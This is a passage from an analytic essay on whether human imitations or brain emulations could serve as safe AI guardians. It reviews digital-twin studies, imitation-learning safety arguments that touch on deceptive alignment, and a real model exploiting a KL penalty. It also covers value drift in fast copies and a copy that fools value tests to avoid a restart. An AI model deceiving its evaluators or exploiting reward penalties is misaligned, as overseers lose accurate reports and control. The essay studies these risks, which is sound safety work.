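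Park and colleagues found the opposite in their revised study, where the best simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. A newer model may explain part of this difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The questions probably matter more, because predicting one attitude from a long list of related attitudes is easier than predicting what someone will do in a new situation.

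Familiar experiments can also make twins look better than they are. The default effect is the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment that the model's training data probably described, but they did not show it in a new experiment. An imitation could likewise pass a published test of character because its training data described the test.

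The twins also tended to give socially desirable answers and expressed more trust in other people than their originals did. In Park and colleagues' games, the prompted simulations came closer than real players to making the choices that would earn the most money. The two studies suggest that an imitation might express kinder attitudes than the person it copies while acting more coldly.

Ordinary records are a poorer starting point than a purpose-made interview. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked each model to complete a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each scale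 and often wrong about those at the extremes. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy an exceptionally good person, because a model is most likely to make exceptional people seem closer to average than they are.

### Why an imitator might be safe

An AI that imitates people imperfectly could still be harmless. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely bad imitation and easy to tell apart from a person. Better training should make such behaviour less likely, whereas an AI that pursues a reward may become more dangerous as it improves.

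Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator developing aims of its own. In one, the component that decides what the system should think about in order to predict well might realise that it could predict better if it controlled the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that everything the component has influenced took place inside one short calculation. The simplest account of its actions is that they affect only that calculation, so it has no reason to plan for the world outside.

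A related worry is that an imitator must be able to plan, since people plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A model might calculate which emails someone would send to order a shipment of computers, but the computers will arrive only if something sends the emails.

They also consider deceptive alignment, in which a hidden agent inside the network imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Some other part of the network would have to do the imitating, and the agent would only approve the results. That approval would add nothing to the imitation ("a rock could do that"), so they expect training to gradually remove the agent and use its capacity for something more useful.

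The argument is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that becomes a tyrant. It also relies on a historical record in which nobody had the chance to control everyone. And it covers only systems trained purely to imitate, whereas the chatbots behind Turchin's sideload were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Adding a reward to an imitator

A pure imitator is about as capable as the person it copies, so developers who want more will be tempted to add a reward. They usually try to keep the result safe by penalising it for straying from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this might fail. For a single decision, the penalty is

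penalty = Σ p(a) × log₂(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the new system takes action a, q(a) is the probability that the imitator would take it, and the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose the trusted person would never press a certain button. If q were exactly zero, pressing it would carry an infinite penalty. But an honest imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure what the person would do, and might give the button a probability of one in a thousand. A system that always pressed it would then pay a penalty of only about 10. If the reward is large enough, that is a price worth paying.

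Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator. After any unprecedented event, the system can earn almost the maximum reward while incurring a total penalty that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe its goal and the event. Both descriptions can be short, so the penalty can be small. Adding more examples of human behaviour reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. They also fine-tuned a real language model in this way, and it exploited the weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

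Their remedy is an imitator that asks the person for help when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved that if an event would be unlikely were the person always acting, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator acts, and that the requests for help quickly become rarer. The ideal version needs far too much computation for anyone to run yet. The imitator also needs the person to remain available, which rules out imitating the dead, and waiting for answers would slow down a guardian that has to act quickly.

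### The alien actress

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, which applies even without a reward. Its clearest statement is Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next word a person wrote, and score it by the probability it gave to that word.
2. Predicting a person can be harder than being one. Someone who makes up a string of nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out in advance which nonsense they will choose.
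3. Training therefore goes on rewarding greater ability after the model has reached the level of the person it predicts.
4. A mind that is very good at this task may be cleverer than the person and think quite differently. It would know which mistakes the person will make without being prone to them.
5. When developers ask it to behave as the person, it acts a part. A good performance on familiar material doesn't reveal what it would do elsewhere.

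*Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* (If Anyone Builds It) illustrates the fourth step with an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without having to get drunk herself.

Wyeth explains the second step in terms of computation. Simulating a person once produces one thing they might say. Estimating the probability of a particular remark takes many runs, because a remark the person would make one time in a thousand comes up in only about one run in a thousand. Training requires probabilities, so it favours any shortcut that avoids those runs, and the shortcut may look nothing like the person's own thinking.

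Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that the training task is not capped at human ability, but denied that this settles what kind of mind the training produces. The dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* questions the comparison with drunkenness. A network that correctly predicts the answers to arithmetic problems may well be doing arithmetic, so predicting a process sometimes involves carrying it out. Researchers would have to look inside a network to learn whether it reproduces a person's reasoning or only predicts the results.

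A language model that simulates a person may not itself be very alien. Anthropic describes language models as actors or authors that simulate characters, but reports that its assistants are strikingly human-like, including in how they generalise from their training.

Cohen and Hutter's replies make it less likely that an actress would scheme to take over the world, since being good at prediction doesn't imply having long-term ambitions. They give much less reason to think she would stay faithful to the part. An actress without ambitions could still misjudge a crisis, which matters if the source person was chosen for their judgement in one.

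### Wyeth's training scheme

Wyeth, who thinks that aligning an AI with someone amounts to gradually uploading them, accepts the actress argument but sees a way around it. Prediction is extra difficult because the learner doesn't know which of many things the person will do. If information the learner already had completely determined the person's next action, a single run of a simulation would predict it, and a cleverer actress would have no advantage.

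Wyeth therefore proposes recording signals from the person's brain and body as they act, and giving these to the learner along with the situation. On its own, this would teach the learner to read decisions the brain has already made. So the trainers would gradually supply older signals, perhaps a fraction of a second old at first, then a minute, then an hour, and the learner would have to work out how the person's state of mind had changed since. Wyeth hopes that the easiest way to do this would be to reproduce the person's thinking.

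He insists on training the network from scratch. A large existing model is already highly capable and may contain the actress before training starts. A new network would probably not start out much smarter than the person, even if the other precautions failed. When a commenter on his essay recommended sideloading, he warned that a fine-tuned model was unlikely to behave properly in new situations and that a prompted one would be worse.

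Heeding the warning would exclude nearly all the data that makes imitation practical today. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, while someone who speaks 15,000 words a day produces about 5.5 million a year. Brain recordings would have to make up for the missing text, and no current method records more than a small part of a living human brain in detail. The scheme therefore faces some of the same technical obstacles as emulation, though it needs less than a full scan.

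Wyeth acknowledges other problems. Training would need very carefully controlled surroundings. Otherwise, the learner would have to predict the outside world as well as the person, which could bring the actress back. The finished imitation would have to keep learning as a human does, and it would probably need much more computing power than an ordinary model of the same ability. Nobody has tried the scheme on a person, and Dai was sceptical of the whole approach because behaviour in unfamiliar situations has been a notorious problem throughout machine learning.

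### Imitating the dead and the famous

Other people can make an imitation of someone without that person knowing, because it requires only the person's records, whereas a destructive brain scan requires their body and normally their consent.

*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes an imitation of a Russian scientist who died in 2022. The imitation is based on a file of about 4,000 pages, including 2,000 of private communications and 1,300 of scientific publications. His mother gave permission and contributed memories and recordings. His friends also relied on presumed consent, which is more plausible for him than for most people because he had spent years promoting technologies to overcome death and his brain is in cryonic storage.

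The imitation lives in a virtual garden with a ginger cat, talks to the mother and friends of the man it imitates, and writes articles. One close friend praised its style and slang, while other people reacted badly, mostly because of Christian belief or their views about consciousness. It forgets things and keeps returning to an unfinished doctorate. Its makers also gave it the man's diabetes and bipolar mood swings. If it feels these conditions rather than only acting them out, its makers chose to make it suffer for the sake of realism.

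Its replies also identify it as a copy and describe its existence with good humour. They are weak evidence of whether Kiriluk would have agreed to being copied, because the copy's makers wrote the instructions for the character giving them.

Famous people are even easier to imitate. Kiriluk's imitation can talk with an imitation of Leo Tolstoy that responds as if it were Tolstoy himself. *Sideloading* points out that language models may already contain a rough model of anyone who has published enough. A company could therefore claim, without consulting a respected person, that their judgement guides its AI.

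The law offers only partial protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives living people rights over their personal data but does not cover the dead, although member states may make their own rules for dead people's data. In the United States, protection depends mostly on state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices as well as their names and images. A California law of the same year requires the estate's permission to use a digital replica of a dead performer in certain films, recordings and other entertainment.

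These American laws mainly cover how people look and sound, so they may barely apply to an imitation that reproduces someone's opinions and way of reasoning only in writing. Copyright protects the wording of letters and diaries, usually for 70 years after the writer's death, but not the facts, opinions or style in them. In practice, relatives may have the strongest veto because they hold the private papers. According to the account of Kiriluk's recreation, parents usually refuse, and his mother was the first to agree.

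Consent from a living person can also be hard to withdraw. Turchin published his own file for anyone to experiment with and expects it to last as long as the internet. Someone who kept their file private could delete it, but removing its influence from a model that a company had already fine-tuned on it would be much harder.

Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* that a "digital doppelgänger", an AI model of a particular person, could preserve some of what people value in a longer life, such as continuing a project or a relationship, even if the person has not literally survived. On this view, an imitation that finished Kiriluk's dissertation might achieve something he cared about. It might also attribute conclusions to him that he would have rejected, and he could not object.

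Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates*, propose conditions under which it is permissible to make and use a digital duplicate of a person. The person must give informed consent, the duplicate must do some good, and anyone who interacts with it must know that it is a duplicate. Its makers must limit the risks, and it must not be used where the real person is needed. A novelist's duplicate that answers readers' questions could meet all these conditions, but a duplicate that held public office probably could not, because citizens need someone who can be held accountable for the decisions.

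## Whether a faster, copied mind would keep the person's values

If developers overcome the technical obstacles and make a faithful copy of a well-chosen person, the copy will begin with that person's values. It will then have its own experiences, possibly much faster than any human has before. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through about 19 years in a week, so a copy of a 40-year-old would have 59 years of memories by the end of that week. According to the sceptical 2026 memo, the first emulations will run at no more than five times human speed, at which the same 19 years would take almost four.

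### How far adult values move in 19 years

Two German surveys cover about the right length of time. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used one to follow 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, though most took part for only some of that time.

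Average values changed slowly. On a nine-point scale, the activists' concern for other people and the environment rose by about 0.2 points, and their interest in success and power fell by about the same amount. The importance they placed on order, politeness and tradition rose by half a point. The general population's values changed in the same directions, mostly before the age of 40. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a guardian, and it suggests choosing someone over 40.

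Individuals' scores changed much more than the averages did. About 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores came from the same people answering differently at different times. But steady trends explained only about 3 to 6 per cent of the variation, so most of the change within individuals was temporary or due to measurement error.

These figures imply that people's scores taken years apart correlate at roughly 0.55. If a project picks someone whose concern for others is two standard deviations above average, in the top 2 per cent, their expected score years later is 1.1 standard deviations above average, or about the top 14 per cent. A person chosen for an exceptional score probably owed part of it to luck, so some of that fall would not be drift.

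Personality changes too. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average agreeableness rose by 0.22 standard deviations and conscientiousness by 0.48, while extraversion fell by 0.78. A copy running a thousand times faster would live through those 75 years in 27 days.

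All these people had ageing bodies and ordinary lives, and Smallenbroek and colleagues think events such as starting a career or a family strongly shape how values develop. If values settle after 40 partly because people's lives do, copying someone could unsettle their values again. The evidence is also limited. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that took a lifespan approach to adult values, one of them the German work. Salamon's 4,000 years of safety research would last about 150 times as long as the longer German survey.

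### Isolation and boredom

When a biological person pauses for one second, a copy running a thousand times faster waits nearly 17 minutes. The copy could slow down to talk, but it would then lose the advantage of its speed. Wyeth accepts that developers could drive an emulation insane by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it, though he expects competent developers to avoid this. They could reduce this isolation by running several emulations together at the same speed, which would make their situation more like being in a spacecraft's crew than in solitary confinement.

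*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on six men who spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Two showed no disturbance or distress. Another reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, and one developed lasting insomnia. A fast copy would experience 520 days in twelve and a half hours. The results suggest that some people could cope with this much confinement, and that a project should test its candidates before scanning them. But the researchers measured mood, sleep and conflict rather than values, which can change even in a person who stays cheerful.

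Astronauts' values changed during missions of roughly six months in a study by Sandal and Smith (2026), *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*. Twelve men answered a questionnaire before their missions, every 30 days in orbit, and once after landing. Benevolence, meaning concern for the people close to them, fell until about halfway through and then recovered. Power and pleasure became more important to them and then less so. By the last questionnaire, most values were close to their starting levels, but power still mattered more than before the mission.

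The astronauts became less benevolent and more interested in power, which would be a dangerous combination in a guardian. But the sample was tiny, and new crew members arrived around the middle of the missions, which may have caused some of the change. The astronauts also knew when they would go home, so a copy with an indefinite job might not recover as they did.

Involuntary isolation is much more harmful. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that almost every study of involuntary isolation lasting ten days or more has found psychological harm, whereas some religious recluses have claimed to benefit from solitude. *The cruel and unusual phenomenology of solitary confinement* reports that prisoners describe severe boredom and a distorted sense of time. A fast copy could experience ten days in 14 minutes, so losing its connection for that long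 might do it serious damage. Milder isolation may also affect people. *Change in five-factor model personality traits during the acute phase*, a study of the coronavirus pandemic, found that trust and curiosity declined modestly among people who had recently been in isolation or quarantine.

### Small errors and a missing body

Turchin warns that a small error in the copy could produce something very similar to a human value but not the same. To guard against this, he relies on testing and on the brain's ability to compensate for dead neurons and even small strokes. But brain damage can change part of a person's character even when their abilities survive. Frontotemporal dementia, for example, often destroys a person's empathy while their memory is still fairly good.

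The kind of error in a copy matters as much as its size. If a copy cared slightly more about fairness and slightly less about loyalty than the original person, it would still be recognisably human, and people might live well under its influence. But a copy that lost compassion while keeping the desire for company and status could be worse than a mind with no interest in people at all.

Errors in how the copy learns would also build up. Suppose a faulty learning rule weakens the copy's concern for strangers by 1 per cent (an invented figure) per subjective year. After 19 subjective years, the copy would keep 83 per cent of that concern, and a test might miss the loss. After a subjective century, which would take about five weeks at a thousand times human speed, it would keep 37 per cent.

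Even a flawless copy would lack the source person's body. Turchin lists the absence of a body and friends among the things that could disturb its state of mind. Sandal and Smith describe two ways surroundings change people's values, which could also apply to a copy. People often play down what they cannot pursue, so a copy that can't have children or grow old with its friends might gradually stop caring about family life. Deprivation can also make a value more important, as in an earlier Mars simulation where pleasure gained importance at a time when the crew strongly disliked their food. A good virtual body would help with both problems, but developers would have to get hunger, tiredness and touch roughly right and decide whether the copy should age.

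### Copies that grow apart

Identical twins with similar upbringings still turn out differently. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* followed twins into young adulthood and found that genes accounted for about half of the differences in a general measure of personality, while experiences the twins did not share and measurement error accounted for the rest. Two copies of one adult would start out far more alike than twins, because they would share every memory, but different work and companions would gradually make them less alike.

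Making more copies increases the chance that one of them goes badly wrong. Suppose the source person's concern for others is two standard deviations above the human average, and each copy's concern drifts at random during a week of fast running, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. Among a thousand copies, the worst would typically end up about 1.6 below the source person, still slightly above the human average. Random drift grows with the square root of time, so after four weeks the worst copy would be about 3.2 below the source person and less caring than almost nine people in ten.

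If the copies decide by majority vote, random differences between them mostly cancel out, and the group may stay close to the source person's values for a long time. This protection fails if one copy can do great harm alone, or if all the copies change in the same direction, as they might if they shared a faulty learning rule or the same unpleasant job.

### A copy's quarrel with its source person

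When the emulation wakes, it remembers having a home, a marriage and a bank account, but the original person still has them. Wyeth imagines an original who forces the emulation to work constantly for no reward. The emulation might escape and try to take over the original's life, believing it was taking back its own. Wyeth does not expect his own emulation to do this, but he concedes that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original.

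Speed would make a quarrel between the source person and the copy harder to settle. In the week the person took to calm down, the copy would live through 19 years, and it might forget the matter or spend years building a case. In the simulated Mars mission, the crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another, although they were volunteers who could leave. A source person who kept authority over a fast copy would be in much the same position as mission control, giving instructions from outside and taking a long time to answer.

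Some of this is preventable. Before the scan, the source person could agree how to divide money and contact with the family, and could give up any authority over the copy, though no agreement can let both of them keep the same marriage. Choosing someone who rarely feels wronged might also help, since two of the six crew members accounted for 85 per cent of the reported conflicts.

### Whether it matters if the copy approves

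Some drift in values may be an improvement. People learn from experience, and few adults would want to return to the opinions they had at twenty. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a critic wrote that his values had changed over ten years and that a faster copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so the change is not necessarily bad.

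The critic thought this approval was nearly worthless as evidence. He attributed 70 per cent of it to tautology, since people judge their values by the values they now have, and 20 per cent to a habit of justifying past decisions. Only the last 10 per cent reflected real consistency, meaning that his earlier self, if asked in advance, would have agreed that the later values were better. He could easily imagine being horrified by a version of himself hundreds of years older. Wyeth answered that minds become much more stable once they mature. The critic agreed that they become more stable, but said even older people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

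The German surveys support Wyeth's claim that change slows after 40, but they did not measure whether people's earlier selves would have approved of the changes. Wright and colleagues offer the critic some support. They asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change over a lifetime, and respondents rated personality as more stable than nearly all the others, including income and health. In the survey data, personality changed as much as many of those characteristics, or more. The respondents were judging people in general, but a source person who made the same mistake would underestimate how different the copy could become.

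Wyeth also falls back on his weaker claim, that an emulation would care at least a little about its source person. He feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and can't imagine wanting him dead. Such affection could plausibly survive a good deal of drift. But a living source person, unlike a past self, can make demands, and may want the copy to keep working. The copy could also still care a little about its source person but have stopped caring about everyone else.

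### From a copied person to a superintelligence

A faithful copy that only thinks faster is still a human mind. Turchin lists several ways to go beyond this, including organising many emulations into groups, stimulating particular brain regions, evolutionary selection and merging minds. Wyeth adds a more cautious method, in which the emulation writes software tools that it fully understands, but he doubts that tools alone would be enough.

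| Route | How ability grows | What happens to the source person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and software tools | The same mind does more in a day | They change only through experience |
| Teams of copies | Many copies divide up the work | Each member keeps them, but the team's rules also shape its decisions |
| Selection among variants | Developers alter many copies and keep the most capable | They survive only if they happen to accompany ability |
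| Direct edits | Developers add memory or change how brain regions work | They depend on side effects that nobody can yet predict |
| Merged minds | Several emulations join into one | They become one influence among several, unless all the minds are copies of one person |

The claim that a copied mind has human values weakens most sharply when developers start choosing among altered copies, because they then decide which mind continues by its performance score. Until then, the copy may change, but only through the sorts of things that also change people.

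Even a weak negative correlation between performance and concern for others would erode that concern if copies were repeatedly selected for performance. Suppose a project makes 1,000 slightly altered copies, keeps the best performer and repeats the process. Let σ be the typical size of the change that one alteration makes to a copy's concern for others. If performance is unrelated to that concern, the typical random drift after n rounds is σ√n. If the correlation is instead −0.1, each round lowers the winner's concern by about 0.1 × 3.24σ, because the best of 1,000 copies performs on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The total loss after n rounds is then about 0.32σn, which overtakes the random drift after about ten rounds and is three times as large after 100.

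In a post on Redwood Research's blog, Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author argue that AI systems become more likely to be misaligned the more often someone modifies them. They compare this to reinforcement learning, which tends to find the flaws in the trainers' measure of good behaviour. Emulations start with better values than an untrained network, but repeated selection could exploit the flaws in a test of their character in the same way.

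Developers could also select for upbringing, since they could vary an emulation's education as well as its biology, as Salamon pointed out. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* reviews experiments designed to shift people's values, including a 30-minute session in which participants read about the benefits of focusing on others, recalled a time they had helped someone and wrote an essay in favour of benevolence. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a human could complete that session in 1.8 seconds. Whoever controlled its surroundings could try thousands of versions and keep the copy that responded as they wished, whether by becoming kinder or more obedient.

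Turchin expects the messiness of the brain to keep most of these routes from producing explosive growth, whereas Salamon warned that once people start editing emulations, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Both could be right, because messiness hinders deliberate redesign much more than it hinders trial and error. An impatient project that relied on trial and error would therefore make faster progress than a careful one, but it would also do more damage to the copy's values.

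How soon this became dangerous would depend on hardware. If developers needed one subjective year to judge each variant, a round would take about nine hours at a thousand times human speed, and ten rounds less than four days. At five times human speed, ten rounds would take two years and occupy a large share of the world's AI chips. So Turchin is probably right about the first emulations, and Salamon's warning would apply once computing became cheap.

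A project could make a few changes to an emulation and then let the improved mind take over the research, since a more capable variant might discover how to improve itself without further drift in its values. But that mind would protect the values it had by then, including any that the earlier changes had damaged. The emulations most willing to be altered would also be the least troubled by creating many broken copies of themselves, so the process would begin with minds poorly suited to the caution it needs.

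### How to detect drift

Sandal and Smith's questionnaire is a starting point for testing whether a copy keeps the person's values. It describes 21 people with different goals, and respondents say how much each one resembles them. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a person would have to take it every 43 minutes to be tested once every 30 subjective days.

Retesting a copy once would show little about whether its values had changed. The German activists' scores on consecutive surveys had a correlation of about 0.6, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation about 0.9 times that of the scores themselves. A copy's score would have to move by about 1.8 of the scores' standard deviations to stand out clearly from ordinary fluctuation. Developers could reduce the noise by averaging many tests or, if they thought it acceptable to make the copies, by giving the same test to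 many short-lived copies started from one saved state.

Deception is harder to deal with, because a copy that has drifted still remembers what it used to believe and can imitate its earlier self convincingly. It has a strong reason to do so if it expects developers to restart it after a bad result. Questionnaires are therefore most useful while the copy has nothing to fear from answering honestly.

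Emulation allows one test that nobody can perform on an ordinary person. Developers could save the copy on its first day, restart that version later, and show it the older copy's decisions mixed with other people's, without saying who made which. If the first-day version consistently rejected the older copy's choices, the values would probably have changed. The test would also measure the 10 per cent that the critic of Wyeth's argument thought was real, because the earlier self would judge the choices directly. The first-day version should also see the reasons for each decision, since the older copy may simply know more. Those reasons might persuade it even if the values had changed, so the source person and some outsiders should judge the same cases.

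Researchers could also compare the emulation's inner workings over time, for example by checking whether another person's distress still affects the same circuits. Turchin thinks an upload could not hide its thoughts, because they are an inner dialogue that others could read. But people are often unaware of their own motives, so someone reading the dialogue might also miss a change in values. Turchin also wants to seal the guardian's code against reverse engineering after testing, to stop anyone from evolving it into something else. This would make later drift in its values harder to detect unless trusted inspectors could still examine the code.

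These checks take time, and the copy must not run ahead of them. If developers went home for eight hours and left a copy running at a thousand times human speed, it would live through most of a year. They could pause it during each review, but a one-hour review after every subjective month would reduce its effective speed from 1,000 to about 420 times human speed, and Salamon's 4,000 years would shrink to fewer than 1,700. A rival project that skipped the reviews would work more than twice as fast.

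## Whether the copy would be conscious and would be the same person

A copy could pass every test of its values without anyone knowing whether it was conscious or whether the source person had survived as the copy. Chalmers treats these as separate questions. The question of consciousness is whether there is anything it is like to be the copy, and the question of personal identity is whether the copy is the person whose brain was scanned. His example of a perfect twin shows why answering one doesn't answer the other. Two people who were identical down to the last molecule would both be conscious, but killing one of them would still be killing a person.

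### What consciousness might depend on

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He accepts that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but he says the same is true of neurons, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

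In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers what the leading theories of consciousness imply for emulation. According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it becomes conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Software could do either, so both theories favour the view that an emulation could be conscious. The biological theory does not, because it ties consciousness to the brain's biology.

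Ned Block, who defends the biological theory, relies partly on an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. They can name only three or four. But if a cue appears after the letters vanish and tells them which row to report, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. They therefore seem to have seen all twelve. If so, people experience more than they can report, which is a problem for global workspace theory. The experiment is weaker evidence that consciousness needs living cells, because a functionalist could look for some other process that explains consciousness and that software could also carry out.

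Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true. He also describes a middle position, that consciousness depends on functions performed below the level of whole neurons, perhaps by the brain's chemistry. On this view, an emulation could be conscious only if developers copied far more than the wiring.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument for functionalism is about a man called Dave, whose neurons engineers gradually replace with artificial devices. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. It goes as follows:

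1. A device takes over from one neuron and responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have done. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. Engineers repeat this until no neurons are left. Dave behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that he is conscious.
3. If the finished system is not conscious, Dave's experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded away.
4. If it stopped suddenly, a single replacement ended it. Engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones, and then divide again. Eventually, a rich experience would have to vanish because of one neuron or a tiny part of one, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
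5. If it faded, Dave would at some point be watching a bright, noisy basketball game and experiencing only dull colours and a distant rumble. He would still believe that everything was vivid. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about his own experience.
6. The remaining possibility is that Dave stays fully conscious, so the finished copy is conscious too.

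Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. He accepts that simulation does not preserve every property, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he thinks it preserves consciousness, just as a simulated computer is still a computer.

The argument covers only a perfect functional copy, while any real emulation would be approximate. Small errors probably would not matter, since consciousness seems unlikely to depend on a single neuron. But an emulation that left out whole chemical systems might behave passably and still differ from the brain in a way that matters to consciousness.

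### Objections from biology

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection edited by Blackford and Broderick (2014). John Danaher's review of the exchange for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out the main objections. Pigliucci warns against confusing a simulation with something that does the same job. A computer model of photosynthesis does not turn sunlight into food, however accurate it is. He adds that neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, which most materials cannot do. Only experiments could show whether silicon neurons would work. Danaher agrees that nobody knows which parts of the brain's machinery a functional copy would have to include.

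In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) thinks the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle" because no device could perfectly replace a neuron. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear waste produced by their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too. But the device may not need one. It has to send a signal whenever the neuron would have, and it might be able to calculate how much waste would have built up without producing any. Seth's example shows that replacement would be much harder than it sounds, but not that it is impossible.

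Seth also argues that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which he doubts. He thinks experience probably grows out of the brain's task of keeping a body alive, which involves predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood oxygen. He sees a contradiction in the hope of living on in an extremely detailed simulation. If such detail is necessary, that suggests something other than computation matters, and the simulation is then no more likely to contain a person than a weather forecaster's computer is to contain a hailstorm. A functionalist can answer that the detail is necessary only to get the computation right. Seth acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument, that his view is a minority one, and that other kinds of hardware might be conscious even if ordinary computers cannot be.

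Mogensen accepts that engineers could replace the neurons but denies that the rest of the argument follows. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. The pattern would continue as devices replaced neurons, but it would become less clear that it was happening in a brain. At some stage there might be no definite answer to whether Dave was conscious. His experience would then neither stop at a definite point nor fade without his noticing.

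Even if experience did stop at an exact point, Mogensen thinks this need not be mysterious. If someone wrote a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again in ever fainter pencil, the writing would eventually disappear, but the socks it described would never become less yellow. The weakest part of his reply, as he says, is the assumption that experience belongs to the brain's activity as a whole. If that is wrong, engineers who replaced only the neurons for vision might leave Dave blind but otherwise conscious, and still insisting that he could see.

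Something like this happens in Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Dave's brain, by contrast, works as well as ever. But Block objects that calling Dave's mind healthy because it functions normally assumes that function is all that matters.

The replacement argument is a good reason to take the possibility of conscious software seriously, but it does not prove that emulations would be conscious. Asking the copy, as Sandberg suggested, would not settle the question either. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, points out that an unconscious copy would perform the machine equivalent of examining its own mind and then sincerely report that it was conscious. Chalmers expects that people whose friends had artificial neurons would soon stop doubting that those friends were conscious. They might be right, but their friends would behave the same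 way whether or not they were conscious.

### Three cases of personal identity

A conscious copy might still be a different person from the original. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that the hope of moving into a computer rests on the widely held assumption that people persist through psychological continuity. On this view, a person survives as whoever has mental states that resemble that person's own and were caused by them in the right way. Other theories lead to different answers, depending on what happens to the original brain.

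| What makes someone the same person | Scanning destroys the brain | The brain survives | Devices replace neurons one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | The person dies | Only the original is the person | The person probably dies along the way |
| Psychological continuity | The person survives as the copy | Both have a strong claim | The person survives |
| Being the closest successor | The person survives as the copy | Only the original is the person | The person survives |

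Chalmers's pessimistic argument begins with a scan that the brain survives. Dave wakes in his own body, and a digital Dave wakes in a computer. Most people would say that the one in the body is Dave and should keep his house and friends. But if the digital Dave is not Dave while the body lives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could make him Dave. Pigliucci uses the same reasoning to conclude that destructive scanning is suicide.

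An optimist could say that the digital Dave is Dave only when there is no closer successor. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to a different body, which many people find hard to accept. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, in which Dave divides, somewhat as he would if surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body. Neither resulting person is strictly the same person as Dave, but both have the connection to him that matters in survival.

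His optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement. Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. He surely survives the first month, and no later month seems different enough to kill him, so he should still be Dave after 100 months. If he can survive the process over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. Instant replacement is the limit of this series, and it closely resembles destroying the brain and starting the copy.

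Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2024) defends a similar distinction, based on how a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who also contributed to *Intelligence Unbound*, think gradual replacement raises the same problems as instant destructive uploading, and they doubt that a person would survive either.

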